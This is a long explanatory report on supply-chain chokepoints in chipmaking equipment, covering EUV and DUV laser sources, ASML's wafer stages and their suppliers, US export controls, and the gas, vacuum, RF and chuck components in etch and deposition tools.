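Komatsu, the Japanese machinery maker that owns Gigaphoton, worked with Mitsubishi Electric to develop the laser for Gigaphoton's EUV light source. The laser averaged about 30 kilowatts at 100,000 pulses a second, and the source reached 330 watts, according to Mizoguchi, who worked on it. ASML had started volume production with a less powerful source. But ASML had bought Cymer, and Nikon and Canon had given up on EUV machines, so Gigaphoton had no customers for its source. Gigaphoton closed the development site in 2022 and donated the laser to Kyushu University.

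Trumpf's position therefore depends on the size of the market as well as on the company's skill. A second firm could probably build a suitable laser, but it would have to turn a demonstration into a product that runs day and night, make it work with ASML's source and get it qualified. Trumpf and its partners took 13 years to get from Cymer's first request to a source ready for volume production. A company that started from the Japanese design might take less time, but it would probably still need several years.

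Solid-state lasers, which produce light in a crystal or glass instead of a gas, might be an alternative to carbon dioxide lasers. *Characterization of 1- and 2-μm-wavelength laser-produced microdroplet-tin plasma for generating extreme-ultraviolet light* (2020) notes that they should turn more of their electricity into light. But they get less EUV out of the tin. *Characterization of angularly resolved EUV emission from 2-μm-wavelength laser-driven Sn plasmas* (2021) suggests that a conversion efficiency of 3% might be enough to match the overall efficiency of today's sources. This is consistent with the budget above, in which the carbon dioxide laser turns about 4% of its electricity into light and 4.7% of that light becomes EUV. At 3% conversion, a solid-state laser would break even if it turned a little over 6% of its electricity into light. These experiments studied the plasma, however,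 and someone would still have to build a laser powerful and reliable enough for a fab.

Entirely different light sources are further away. A Chinese start-up has shown a 15-watt prototype, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The American start-up xLight has a $150 million federal award to build a prototype based on a particle accelerator, according to Lapedus's *The Latest News In Lithography*.

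The last test is stocks, and neither ASML nor Trumpf publishes how many spare lasers it holds. Each laser contains 450,000 parts and takes about ten weeks to assemble. At the 65 standard EUV machines ASML planned for 2026, Trumpf would have a dozen lasers in assembly at any time, which is a small reserve. If Trumpf stopped production, new EUV machines would stop shipping within months, while existing machines would keep running for as long as ASML had spare parts to repair them. Trumpf is therefore a chokepoint for new EUV capacity and, more slowly, for existing capacity.

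ASML owns a stake in Zeiss SMT but has less control over Trumpf, which belongs to the Leibinger family. Trumpf's EUV sales were €724 million in the year to June 2025, about a sixth of the group's total. ASML sold 48 EUV machines in 2025, so that is around €15 million per machine, including any service and spare parts. Trumpf's operating profit fell from €501 million to €59 million in that financial year because its other customers bought less. Its EUV business kept growing, so Trumpf has good reason to protect it, but the company that makes ASML's most important laser still depends largely on the market for machine tools.

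### How a DUV laser works

Excimer lasers produce DUV light directly from short-lived molecules, without a hot tin plasma. Argon does not normally bond with fluorine, but an argon atom that has absorbed enough energy can. Nanoseconds later, the molecule releases that energy as ultraviolet light and falls apart. Argon fluoride emits at 193 nanometres and krypton fluoride at 248. Optics & Photonics News' *The Enduring Impact of Excimer Lasers* (2026) traces both to experiments in 1975.

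The short life of these molecules makes the laser efficient. Any laser needs more molecules in the excited state than in the relaxed state, because relaxed molecules absorb the light that excited ones emit. An excimer laser has almost no relaxed molecules because they break up at once.

The laser's chamber holds argon or krypton, a little fluorine and a large amount of neon, a gas whose supply has failed before. A high-voltage pulse sends a discharge through the gas between two long electrodes, the molecules form, and the chamber emits a flash of light. A fan blows fresh gas into the gap before the next discharge, about a six-thousandth of a second later in a modern 193-nanometre laser. The GT62A, a Gigaphoton laser for immersion machines, produces 90 watts, according to an abstract published by SPIE, the optics society. At 6,000 pulses a second, that is 15 millijoules per pulse, 50% more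 than the EUV source in the example above.

The raw 193-nanometre light spans several hundred picometres, which is too wide a range for a lithography lens. The lens is made almost entirely of silica, so it focuses each wavelength at a slightly different distance. The scanner needs a range of a few tenths of a picometre, about a thousand times narrower. The laser therefore contains a line-narrowing module, in which prisms widen the beam and a grating, a mirror with fine parallel grooves, reflects each wavelength at a different angle, so that only a narrow band returns to the chamber for amplification.

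This filtering wastes most of the light, so makers of high-power lasers use two chambers. The first produces a weak beam with a very narrow spectrum, and the second amplifies it.

### Why lasers need new chambers

A DUV laser that fires 6,000 times a second for 12 hours a day produces about 95 billion pulses a year, and each discharge wears away a little of the electrodes. As they change shape, the discharge becomes less even and the pulses vary more in energy. The laser gas contains fluorine, which is highly reactive and attacks the metal, forming dust that can settle on the chamber's windows. The fluorine also gets used up, so the laser needs regular refills of gas.

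The light also damages the optics. Each photon at 193 nanometres carries enough energy to break chemical bonds, and over billions of pulses this degrades both the coatings and the glass. The line-narrowing module is especially vulnerable because any heating shifts its prisms and grating, which changes the wavelength.

Fabs therefore replace whole modules at intervals. Gigaphoton's business planning chief, 高久 (2025), describes how this works in *サステナブルなギガフォトンのビジネスモデル* ("Gigaphoton's sustainable business model"). Toolmakers buy the laser, but the chipmaker pays Gigaphoton for each pulse it uses, and the price includes replacement parts. Gigaphoton collects and refurbishes the worn modules, then sends them out again. It has an incentive to improve its parts because it earns more if they last longer.

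The arrangement also ties every fab to the company that made its lasers. A chipmaker cannot put a Gigaphoton chamber in a Cymer laser. If either company stopped servicing its lasers, they would begin to fail as their chambers wore out, even if the scanners still worked perfectly.

### Cymer and Gigaphoton

Cymer was larger than Gigaphoton when ASML bought it. *ASML-Cymer merger imminent after Korean approval* (2013) reports that the Korean competition authority put Cymer's share of the 2011 market for DUV sources at 72% and Gigaphoton's at 28%. These shares are 15 years old. Gigaphoton has grown since then, from 1,000 lasers shipped in total by 2011 to 2,500 by 2025, but Cymer may have grown just as fast.

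| | Cymer | Gigaphoton |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | ASML, since 2013 | Komatsu, sole owner since 2011 |
| Home | San Diego, California | Oyama, Japan |
| Share of DUV sources, 2011 | 72% | 28% |
| Toolmakers it sells to | ASML and rivals | ASML, Nikon and Canon |
| EUV sources | Part of every ASML EUV machine | Dropped for chipmaking; still developed for mask inspection |

Chipmakers such as TSMC, Samsung, SK hynix, Micron and Kioxia buy service from Gigaphoton. According to the company's slides, the annual market is about $0.35 billion for lithography light sources and $600 billion for semiconductors. Light source sales therefore equal about 0.06% of chip sales, although almost every chip depends on these light sources.

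ASML bought Cymer for €1.95 billion (Flaherty, 2013, *Japan Clears ASML's €2B Cymer Buy After Further Review*). ASML wanted to speed up work on the EUV source, which was straining Cymer's finances. In 2012 the sources in ASML's early EUV machines delivered 7 to 10 watts instead of the planned 100. But the purchase gave ASML control of a company that sold lasers to its competitors. Korea therefore required separate sales teams, a barrier to sharing confidential information, and fair terms for buying and selling light sources (MLex, 2013, *KFTC issues remedies in ASML's acquisition of Cymer*). ASML promised to keep supplying other toolmakers and to let its own customers choose their light source.

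Only two companies make the lasers that DUV scanners need to run, but ASML's scanners accept lasers from either. A chipmaker ordering a new scanner can therefore switch laser suppliers without waiting for anything to be invented or redesigned, although it would still want to test the new laser in its own process.

Capacity would be the main obstacle. If the 2011 shares still held and Gigaphoton failed, Cymer would have to raise its output by about 40%, which toolmakers can manage in a good year. If Cymer failed, Gigaphoton would have to raise its output to more than three and a half times its current level, which would take new factories, more trained staff and more of the special optics that both companies need. Cymer is therefore a chokepoint for DUV lithography for as long as Gigaphoton would need to expand, while Gigaphoton is probably not one for new scanners. But each company is almost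 the only source of the replacement chambers needed to run the lasers it already has in fabs.

### What San Diego means for US law

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which examines foreign takeovers for risks to national security, had to approve the purchase, and it did. Cymer came under Dutch ownership, but its factory, engineers and exports remained subject to American law.

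US export rules reach ASML's machines in several ways. Most directly, the US government can require a licence to export a module built in San Diego to Veldhoven, where ASML puts it into a machine. A foreign machine can also fall under US rules if controlled American parts make up more than a certain share of its value. For most goods going to China the threshold is 25%, but in 2023 the US Commerce Department set it at zero for certain DUV scanners, with an exemption for countries that have their own export controls on the scanners. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to some goods made abroad with American technology, even if they contain few American parts.

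ASML's only source of EUV light is Cymer in San Diego, which gives the United States something close to a veto over EUV machines. If the US government stopped exports from San Diego, ASML could not finish an EUV machine for anyone, including customers in Europe. Moving the work to the Netherlands would take years and might not free ASML from US export rules, since the technology would still come from America. ASML also has other American links. *ASML* (Frontier | Winston, 2026) traces EUV to research at three US national laboratories, and the company bought another American lithography firm, Silicon Valley Group, in 2001. The laser that Trumpf makes in Germany also uses windows from an American company.

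Cymer gives the United States much less power over DUV machines than over EUV machines. ASML could fit Gigaphoton's lasers to its DUV scanners, up to the limit of Gigaphoton's capacity, which would remove the largest American module from the machine. The US government would then have to rely on the foreign direct product rule or on the cooperation of the Dutch and Japanese governments. This matters because the dispute with China is now over DUV. The Netherlands, after pressure from Washington, already blocks the sale of EUV machines to China, but Chinese fabs still buy many DUV scanners.

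## Who makes the parts that hold and move the wafer?

The mask and the wafer must be positioned exactly when the light reaches them. ASML designs the stages that carry them, and contract builders such as VDL make many of the parts. The clamps that hold the wafer come from a factory in Berlin that ASML bought in 2020. Most of the outside suppliers would be easier to replace than Zeiss or Trumpf, because ASML has much of the design knowledge itself.

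### Printing in motion

A scanner lights only a narrow strip of the mask at a time. To print a whole field, the area it exposes in one pass, it moves the mask through the light in one direction and the wafer in the other. It repeats this in almost 100 places on each wafer, according to ASML's *Mechanics and mechatronics*. The optics shrink the pattern by a factor of four, so the mask has to travel four times as fast as the wafer, or 2.8 metres a second if the wafer moves at 0.7. A High-NA machine shrinks the pattern by a factor of eight along the direction of travel, so at the same wafer speed its mask would have to move at 5.6 metres a second.

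Suppose the mask's motion lags one nanosecond behind the wafer's. In that time the wafer travels

$$0.7\ \text{m/s} \times 10^{-9}\ \text{s} = 0.7\ \text{nm}$$

and the pattern lands 0.7 nanometres from where it should. Scanners usually reverse direction from one field to the next to save time, so a constant lag would shift neighbouring fields in opposite directions and leave them 1.4 nanometres out of step. The NXE:3800E lines up layers printed on different machines to within 0.9 nanometres, according to van Gerven, in *ASML's high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools*. A single nanosecond would use up most of that allowance.

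The stages also have to reach a steady speed quickly. ASML says the wafer accelerates at 5 g and the mask at 15 g, where 1 g is the acceleration of a falling object. At 5 g, the wafer reaches 0.7 metres a second in 14 milliseconds, over 5 millimetres.

ASML saves more time by using two wafer tables. While the scanner exposes one wafer, sensors map the next, and then the tables swap places. *TWINSCAN* (Timings, 2021), a history published by ASML, dates the first shipment of such a machine to 2001 and describes the platform as still the only one with two complete wafer stages.

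### Magnets and soft mounts

The wafer tables float on magnetic fields. A linear motor works like an ordinary electric motor unrolled flat, with coils that push against a row of permanent magnets. A planar motor spreads the coils and magnets over a surface, so it can move the table in any horizontal direction, lift it and correct its tilt. Because the table touches nothing as it moves, there is no friction to make the motion jerky and no bearing to shed particles or leak grease into the vacuum of an EUV machine.

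A motor that accelerates a table at 5 g pushes with a force five times the table's weight, and an equal force pushes back on whatever holds the motor. If the frame that carries the optics held the motor, the image would shake. Designers therefore let the force move a heavy balance mass in the direction opposite to the table.

The optics and position sensors sit on a separate frame on soft mounts, which filter out vibrations from the floor. A frame that naturally bounces once a second passes on only about 1/900 of a vibration that shakes the floor 30 times a second. Slower vibrations get through more easily, so the machine also needs sensors and motors that counteract them.

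### Measuring to less than an atom

ASML's sensors measure the wafer's position 20,000 times a second, to about 60 picometres, less than the width of a silicon atom. A wafer moving at 0.7 metres a second travels 35 micrometres between readings, so the control system has to predict the motion as well as measure it.

An interferometer, like those Zeiss uses to check its mirrors, can measure the stage's position by bouncing laser light off a mirror on the stage. The signal brightens and dims once each time the stage moves half a wavelength. Half a wavelength is 316 nanometres for the red lasers common in such instruments, so a resolution of 60 picometres requires dividing each cycle into about 5,000 parts.

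Air limits the accuracy of this method because the speed of light in air changes with temperature. If the air along a 30-centimetre path warms by a hundredth of a degree, the reading shifts by about 3 nanometres. An encoder avoids most of this error by reading a finely ruled grid from a short distance, so the light crosses much less air. Nikon's *High Precision Position Measurement* describes both methods and says that Nikon developed its own encoder system. ASML's newer immersion machines also use encoder grids. EUV machines largely avoid this problem because they operate in a vacuum.

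### Holding the wafer flat

In a DUV machine, the wafer table can hold the wafer by pumping out the air beneath it, so that the air above presses it down. An EUV machine has no air above the wafer, so it uses an electrostatic clamp instead. Electrodes under a thin insulating layer draw opposite charges to the underside of the wafer, and the attraction pulls the wafer flat.

A 300-millimetre wafer weighs about 130 grams, so gripping it is easy even when it accelerates at 5 g. Keeping it flat and at a constant temperature is much harder. An EUV image stays sharp over a depth of roughly λ/NA², which is 124 nanometres in a standard machine and 45 in a High-NA one. A speck of dust under the wafer can push part of it out of focus. Clamps support the wafer on many tiny pins so that most specks fall between them.

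Silicon expands by 2.6 millionths of its length for each degree it warms. An unclamped wafer that warmed by a thousandth of a degree would grow by 0.8 nanometres from edge to edge, about as much as the whole alignment allowance. The scanner can correct for even expansion, but the distortion from uneven heating is harder to correct, so the clamp has to restrain the wafer and carry heat away evenly.

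### ASML designs the stages

Nikon and Canon made their own hardware, but in its early years ASML lacked the money to do so and bought its lenses, motors and stages from other companies, according to *ASML* (Frontier | Winston, 2026). Philips had a prototype of an electric stage in its research laboratory but left it out of the 1984 deal that created ASML, as Bits&Chips' *The mystery of ASML's wafer stage* recounts. Instead, ASML got 17 machines that were impossible to sell because of their oil-based drive. Bits&Chips now counts the electric stage among the foundations of ASML's technology, along with its alignment system and Zeiss's optics.

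ASML has since redesigned the stage several times. The version it launched in 2008 was much lighter and helped raise output by 30%, to more than 200 wafers an hour. The NXE:3800E uses wafer stages that ASML first developed for High-NA. According to ASML slides published by EUV Litho, a High-NA machine shares five of its eight main parts with a standard one. Sharing parts makes new machines less risky to develop, but a halt in production of a shared part would affect both kinds of machine.

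ASML itself also makes the "top module" of its EUV machines, which contains the mask stage and the robot that loads the mask, at its factory in Wilton, Connecticut (Brunton, 2023). A more recent ASML page, *No two days are alike in this fast-paced precision cleanroom environment*, says the stage and robot are still assembled and tested there. No outside supplier can withhold the finished module, but the US government could block its export, as it could with light sources from San Diego. Wilton is therefore a second American chokepoint for EUV machines, unless ASML can assemble mask stages elsewhere.

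### What VDL builds

VDL Groep is a family-owned Dutch company that also makes buses. Its subsidiary VDL ETG began as Philips's machine factories and joined the group in 2006. VDL Groep slides from around 2020 show coil assemblies for planar motors, wafer-handling units and a vacuum chamber for an EUV light source. VDL winds the coils, seals them for use in a vacuum, builds in water cooling, and assembles and tests the permanent magnets. The strongest permanent magnets contain rare earths, which come mostly from China.

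VDL's slides do not name the buyer of each part, but ASML's *Find jobs at our partners* lists VDL ETG as a design and manufacturing partner. The same page calls NTS, another contract manufacturer, one of ASML's top suppliers of mechatronic systems, which combine mechanics, electronics and control. Neither ASML nor VDL publishes how much of ASML's stage hardware VDL makes, or whether VDL is the only supplier of any of it.

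VDL Groep's *Annual Report 2025* gives high-tech sales of €1.925 billion, down 9% from the year before. That is about a sixth of what ASML spent on parts and modules for its products, according to ASML's accounts. VDL's share of that spending must be lower, since its high-tech business also serves medical, aerospace and other customers.

The difficulty of replacing VDL depends on who designed the part. If VDL makes the part from ASML's complete drawings, an arrangement called build-to-print, ASML can give those drawings to another company, which then needs the machines, trained staff and time to pass qualification. If ASML specifies only what the part must do and VDL designs it, which is called build-to-spec, the new company may also have to develop a working design, unless ASML has secured the rights to VDL's.

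Engineers can find it hard to work out afterwards why their own design works. Bert van der Pasch, an ASML specialist in position measurement, told Timings about a scanner with seven possible faults in its dynamics. The engineers changed all seven at once and the problem disappeared, but they never found out which change had solved it. A competitor would have to find its own solution unless it had the final drawings, which a contractor could copy without understanding them.

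VDL has been moving from making parts to customers' drawings (build-to-print) towards designing them to customers' specifications (build-to-spec), which is making it harder to replace. It had about 400 design engineers at the time of the slides. But VDL also offers to move customers' projects to new sites, at first with all the original suppliers, and advertises a 30% cut in costs within six months of the transfer. This is a marketing claim, and the most difficult modules probably take longer, but it suggests that at least some of the work can move between factories fairly quickly.

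Where ASML relies on VDL alone for a part made to ASML's drawings, it does so by choice. Losing VDL suddenly would still hurt ASML, because another supplier would first have to qualify. VDL's spread of factories reduces that risk. In June 2025 it opened a plant in Vietnam and reopened an enlarged one in Singapore, adding to its sites in the Netherlands, Switzerland, China and the United States. However, VDL Groep (2026) reports a sharp rise in its order book in the first half of the year, so spare capacity may be shrinking.

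### Who makes the position sensors?

The American optics company Zygo sells interferometers for mask and wafer stages. Environmental Expert's company profile *Zygo Corporation* advertises a single laser head that can serve up to 22 measurement axes. Each stage can move in three directions and rotate in three, so a scanner with two wafer stages and one mask stage needs at least 18 measurement axes.

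Zygo supplies ASML, which nominated it for a supplier award for quality (Zygo, 2025). Zygo's announcement of the nomination quotes the head of its optics division but does not identify the parts, which could be sensors, mirrors or other optics.

According to an article in Bits&Chips (2023), ASML approached the British company Renishaw in 2018 about a wafer stage for inspection machines, with a specification based on a laser encoder that Renishaw already sold. Renishaw owned the method behind the encoder. Another supplier would have to match the encoder's performance and fit the same stage, which is harder than working from a drawing. But the stage was for inspection machines, so this does not show that Renishaw supplies ASML's scanners.

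ASML has its own experts in position measurement, and its Wilton site works on optical sensors and measurement systems, according to ASML's *Wilton at a glance*. ASML does not disclose who makes the encoder grids for its scanners. Zygo, Renishaw and Nikon can all measure stages this way, so the basic technology has more than one source. A particular sensor or grid may still come from a single supplier, and replacing it could mean redesigning and recalibrating the stage.

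### Why ASML bought Berliner Glas

Berliner Glas began in 1952 as a glassworks and wholesaler and became an ASML supplier in 1991, according to ASML's *Berliner Glas Group*. It makes wafer tables and clamps, chucks that hold masks, and mirror blocks, which give a stage's position sensors a reference surface. When ASML agreed to buy the company in July 2020, Berliner Glas Group (2020) said the sale would give ASML technical capabilities important to its future EUV and DUV machines. That November, ASML (2020) announced that it had completed the purchase.

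ASML quickly sold the parts of Berliner Glas it did not need. ASML (2021) transferred the technical-glass division to the Swiss group Glas Trösch in April. *Jenoptik intends to acquire Berliner Glas Medical and SwissOptic* (2021) announced the sale of the medical business and a Swiss optics firm that October. These sales suggest that ASML wanted the clamp technology and the people who understood it rather than a general glass business.

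The remaining company, now ASML Berlin, had sales of €471 million in 2025, 35% more than the year before. About 94% of those sales were to other ASML companies, according to its audited accounts (*Testatsexemplar*). Under a contract from December 2021, ASML's Dutch subsidiary sets the product specifications, production plans and investment budget, and makes the main decisions on purchasing and research. On paper, the Berlin company, which once owned its own method, is now a contract manufacturer. But it still has the equivalent of 337 full-time staff in research and development, and it lists the loss of key employees among its main risks.

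The purchase gave ASML control of the clamps but not a second source. In 2025, the Berlin factory's priorities included making more electrostatic clamps for EUV machines and more carbide-ceramic wafer chucks for immersion machines. Neither kind of machine can print without something to hold the wafer. ASML does not disclose whether another company could make either part to its standards.

At the end of 2025, ASML Berlin held only €6.7 million of finished products, less than a week's output, although ASML may keep more in Veldhoven. Its half-finished products were worth €173 million, equal to more than four months of sales, which suggests that the parts take a long time to make. Demand for replacement parts is also rising, so a stoppage could eventually affect machines already in fabs.

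The Berlin factory is therefore probably a chokepoint for EUV machines and possibly for immersion machines too, even though ASML owns it. ASML (2022) reported a fire in part of the factory in January of that year. ASML Berlin has since temporarily moved some production to a rented site while it replaces old buildings next to the main factory. It expects to finish the new buildings by 2028 and planned to invest about €147 million in 2026.

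ASML Berlin has more than 300 suppliers of its own. It buys some key materials that only one or a few companies supply, though it tries to have at least two suppliers for each product. It does not name these materials or their makers in its accounts.

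## Which parts do etch and deposition toolmakers buy in?

The plasma machines that etch and coat wafers contain no part as hard to replace as a Zeiss mirror. Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron can buy most of the parts around a plasma chamber from two to four established makers. But each chipmaker tunes its process to one maker's part and has to test the process again after switching to another's. For mass flow controllers and vacuum valves, the largest maker of each also has so much of the market that its rivals would need about a year to replace its output.

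Etch and deposition tools accounted for about $49 billion, or roughly 40%, of the world's spending on wafer fabrication equipment in 2025, according to the *Summary Report 2025* from VAT, a Swiss maker of vacuum valves.

### Gas lines and flow controllers

A plasma chamber runs a recipe, which sets the gases, pressure, power, temperature and time for each step. The gases arrive through a gas panel, a cabinet with a separate line for each gas. The American company Ichor builds these panels, and its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), lists regulators, valves, pressure sensors and mass flow controllers among the parts of a line.

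The mass flow controller meters the gas. In the most familiar type, some of the gas passes through a small heated tube and carries heat downstream. Sensors measure the temperature at two points along the tube, and the difference shows how fast the gas is flowing. The controller then adjusts a valve until the flow matches the recipe. Other types calculate the flow from the gas pressure at a narrow opening.

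Engineers measure the flow in standard cubic centimetres per minute (sccm), the volume the gas would fill at atmospheric pressure and 0°C. One sccm is about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ molecules a second. A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 700 square centimetres, with roughly 10¹⁵ atoms on each, so the time one sccm needs to deliver a molecule for every surface atom is

$$\frac{700 \times 10^{15}}{4.5 \times 10^{17}\ \text{s}^{-1}} \approx 1.6\ \text{s}$$

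Some deposition tools build a film one atomic layer at a time, so even a brief error in a flow this small changes the dose.

The Japanese company HORIBA (2025) estimated that it had about 60% of the world market for mass flow controllers in April 2025. HORIBA (2017) put its share at more than 50%. *Global Semiconductor Mass Flow Controller Market 2025*, from a seller of market research, gives HORIBA 61% and the top five makers together 85%, though the 61% may repeat HORIBA's own figure. The other makers it lists include Fujikin and Hitachi Metals (now Proterial) in Japan, MKS in the United States and Sevenstar in China.

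The memory-chip boom of 2017 and 2018 caused a shortage of critical subsystems, according to *mass flow controllers*, a page from SEMI, the industry's trade association. The shortage gave toolmakers a good reason to spread their orders among more suppliers, but HORIBA's share still grew.

### Valves and pressure

Each gas line has small diaphragm valves, in which a thin flexible disc opens or blocks the gas's path. The disc also seals the valve's moving parts off from the gas, so they cannot contaminate it. In its *Form 10-K* (2026), Ultra Clean Holdings, Ichor's main rival, names Fujikin and the American firms Swagelok and Parker Hannifin among its competitors in gas-line parts. Ichor also makes diaphragm valves and says they fit all competing systems.

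VAT specialises in the larger valves on the chamber itself. One opens to let a robot pass a wafer in and out. Another sits between the chamber and its vacuum pump and controls the pressure. Suppose a recipe feeds 200 sccm into a chamber at 2 pascals, about one fifty-thousandth of atmospheric pressure. The gas expands 50,000-fold, so the pump has to remove

$$200\ \text{cm}^3/\text{min} \times 50{,}000 = 10^7\ \text{cm}^3/\text{min} \approx 170\ \text{litres/s}$$

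A pump that can remove 2,000 litres a second would pull the pressure down to less than a tenth of what the recipe calls for, so the valve closes partway to slow the pumping. In a 30-litre chamber, the gas is replaced nearly six times a second, and the valve has to respond just as quickly when the recipe moves to its next step.

VAT, which has supplied the chip industry since 1988, puts its share of the semiconductor vacuum valve market at around 70% in 2025. That year it won 150 specifications, each a customer's decision to design a VAT product into a new machine. VAT expects these to bring in revenue two to five years later. To replace VAT in today's machines, a rival would therefore have to get toolmakers to change design choices they made years ago.

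### Why a generator needs a match

A radio-frequency (RF) generator powers the plasma, typically supplying a few kilowatts at 13.56 megahertz. The rapidly changing voltage drives electrons back and forth through the gas, and those that hit atoms and molecules hard enough knock more electrons loose.

Getting the power into the gas is the difficult part. Makers design their generators and cables for a load with an impedance of 50 ohms. Impedance is the ratio of voltage to current, and a plasma might have an impedance of only 5 ohms. Where the two meet, some of the wave travelling down the cable bounces back. With Z₀ for the cable and Z for the plasma, the reflected share of the voltage is

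$$\Gamma = \frac{Z - Z_0}{Z + Z_0} = \frac{5 - 50}{5 + 50} \approx -0.82$$

Power varies with the square of the voltage, so the reflected share is 0.82², or about 67%. A 3-kilowatt generator would put only 1 kilowatt into the plasma, and the other 2 would return as heat. Turning up the power does not help for long, because generators cut their output to prevent damage when too much power is reflected.

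Real plasmas reflect more power than this example because they also store energy, much as a capacitor does. This storage adds reactance to the plasma's impedance. If the 5-ohm plasma also has a capacitive reactance of 50 ohms, the reflected share rises to 82%.

A matching network fixes the problem with a few coils and capacitors between the cable and the chamber. A coil with a reactance of 65 ohms in series with the plasma cancels the plasma's 50 ohms of reactance and leaves 15 ohms over. A capacitor of 16.7 ohms across the line then brings the combined impedance to 50 ohms. Apart from small losses in the network, all the power now reaches the plasma.

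But the match holds only for that plasma. When the recipe changes the gas, pressure or power, the plasma's impedance changes too. If its reactance drops from 50 ohms to 45, a network that matched it perfectly will reflect 20% of the power. The network therefore has to keep adjusting. Motors turn its variable capacitors, which can take a noticeable fraction of a second, and many generators also shift their frequency slightly, which is much faster. If a step lasts one second and the match takes half a second to settle, the plasma is at the wrong power for half the step.

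To deliver 3 kilowatts to a 5-ohm load, the matching network has to carry about 24 amps, and the plasma in this example has more than 1,200 volts across it. At that current, every tenth of an ohm of stray resistance turns 60 watts into heat. Makers of matching networks therefore often use capacitors with a vacuum between the plates, which waste very little power and withstand high voltages.

### Who makes the power equipment?

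The American companies Advanced Energy and MKS are leading makers of RF generators and matching networks. Daihen in Japan and Trumpf, which makes the EUV drive laser, also make them. The Swiss company Comet makes vacuum capacitors, generators and complete matching networks, and its *Annual Report 2025* gives sales of CHF 257 million for the division that makes all three. Comet (2026) says in a fact sheet that it supplies every top-tier toolmaker and leads its "relevant markets", a claim too vague to compare with HORIBA's or VAT's figures.

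Toolmakers may have fewer independent sources of matching networks than there are companies making them. A network from one of Comet's rivals still needs capacitors, and if Comet made those too, a toolmaker that switched to the rival would still depend on Comet.

MKS makes an unusually wide range of parts for the same chamber. Its *Annual Report 2025* lists pressure gauges, flow controllers, valves, RF generators and matching networks. It also lists remote plasma sources, which break up a gas outside the chamber to produce reactive atoms. Deposition tools use these atoms to clean film off the chamber walls between wafers. MKS says it addresses over 85% of the market for wafer fabrication equipment, which means it has products for those tools, not 85% of the sales. No customer accounts for more than a tenth of its revenue, so it depends much less on any one toolmaker than Ichor or Ultra Clean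 does. But a stoppage at MKS, such as the one after a ransomware attack in 2023, can leave a toolmaker short of several parts at once.

### The chuck

The electrostatic chuck in an etch chamber holds the wafer the same way the clamp in an EUV machine does, but it has to remove far more heat. An uncooled wafer absorbing 1 kilowatt from the plasma would warm by about 11°C a second. The etch rate depends on temperature, so a chuck that cools the wafer unevenly can cause chips on the same wafer to differ.

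Even a flat wafer touches the chuck at only some points, and very little heat crosses the gaps in a vacuum. The tool fills them with helium, which conducts heat well but also pushes the wafer upward. At a typical pressure of around 2,000 pascals, the force is

$$2{,}000\ \text{Pa} \times 0.071\ \text{m}^2 \approx 140\ \text{N}$$

This force equals the weight of about 14 kilograms, more than a hundred times the weight of the wafer. The electric attraction has to overcome it across the whole surface, and the wafer has to come free cleanly when the step ends.

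A chuck is a ceramic plate on a metal base with cooling channels. The plate contains electrodes and often several separate heaters. The maker has to fire the ceramic without cracking it and join it to a metal that expands at a different rate. Toolmakers design some chucks themselves. The leading suppliers include NGK, Shinko Electric, Toto and Kyocera. All four are Japanese, so although a toolmaker can choose among them, a single Japanese export restriction could affect them all.

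### Linings and seals

The plasma attacks the chamber as well as the wafer, so toolmakers cover the walls with replaceable linings. Fluorine plasma erodes quartz linings fairly quickly, but the products are mostly gases, which the pump removes. Aluminium oxide lasts longer but forms aluminium fluoride, a solid that can flake off and ruin chips. Many etch chambers are therefore coated with yttrium oxide, which erodes even more slowly. Major suppliers include CoorsTek in the United States and Kyocera for the ceramic parts, and Heraeus in Germany for the quartz. Lam makes some of its silicon chamber parts itself, through its subsidiary Silfex.

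Fabs also send worn parts out for cleaning and recoating. Ultra Clean does this work and names KoMiCo and Pentagon among its rivals. Its cleaning processes are proprietary, so a customer that switches to another cleaner may have to requalify the same parts from the same manufacturer.

The rubber rings that seal the chamber cost little compared with a generator or a chuck, but one failed ring can let air in and stop the tool. Ordinary rubber breaks down in hot, fluorine-rich plasma. Perfluoroelastomers last much longer because they have fluorine atoms in place of the hydrogen atoms that the plasma would attack. Two of the best-known brands are Kalrez, which DuPont developed, and Chemraz, from Greene Tweed, another American company.

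### Pumps and waste gas

A chamber at 2 pascals usually needs two kinds of pump. A turbomolecular pump next to the chamber has rows of blades that spin tens of thousands of times a minute and knock gas molecules towards the outlet. It cannot push gas out against atmospheric pressure, so it feeds the gas to a dry pump that can, often on the floor below. A dry pump has no oil in the gas path, because oil vapour could drift back and contaminate the wafer.

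Edwards, a British company owned by Sweden's Atlas Copco, and Ebara of Japan are leading makers of dry pumps. Powder from deposition gases can clog these pumps, so fabs service them regularly and usually keep spares. Losing a pump supplier would therefore affect existing machines later than losing a supplier of parts that nobody stocks.

The gas leaving the pump may be toxic, catch fire in air, or warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide. Abatement systems break it down with a flame or a plasma and usually wash the products out with water. Edwards and Ebara make these systems too, as does DAS Environmental Experts in Germany. The chamber could etch a wafer without abatement, but releasing the untreated gas would be unsafe and illegal.

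Fabs often choose the dry pumps and abatement systems themselves, so a toolmaker may be able to ship a machine before its customer can run it. Barbarini of Yole Group lists RF power, vacuum modules and abatement among the subsystems that few suppliers make, according to DQI.

### The companies that assemble the gas panel

Toolmakers rarely put all these parts together themselves. Ichor and Ultra Clean, both based in California, build gas panels for them, and Ultra Clean also builds larger sections of machines. Both depend heavily on two customers:

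| | Ichor | Ultra Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Sales in 2025 | $948 million | $2.1 billion |
| Share from Lam and Applied together | 76% | 58.7% |
| Net result in 2025 | Loss of $53 million | Loss of $181 million |

Most of Ultra Clean's loss came from a write-down on past acquisitions, according to Quartr's *Ultra Clean (UCTT) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026). But the contrast with VAT, which made an operating profit of 25% of sales, also reflects a difference in bargaining power. VAT sells valves of its own design, while the toolmakers generally own the designs of what Ultra Clean builds for them and can license those designs to a competitor. Neither Ultra Clean nor Ichor has contracts that guarantee a minimum volume. Some of Ichor's main customers also require it to consult them before it enters a new line of business, borrows more than a set amount or changes its senior management. ASML was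 among Ichor's three biggest customers in 2025 but accounted for no more than 10% of its sales, so it offsets the power of the other two less than its rank suggests.

The toolmakers also depend on the builders. Ultra Clean and Ichor each name the other as a main competitor in gas panels, so if one failed, the other would have to take on much of its work. This might happen fairly quickly, since Ichor can build and test a panel in as little as 20 to 30 days after an order, and because the toolmaker owns the design, a new builder could work from the existing one.

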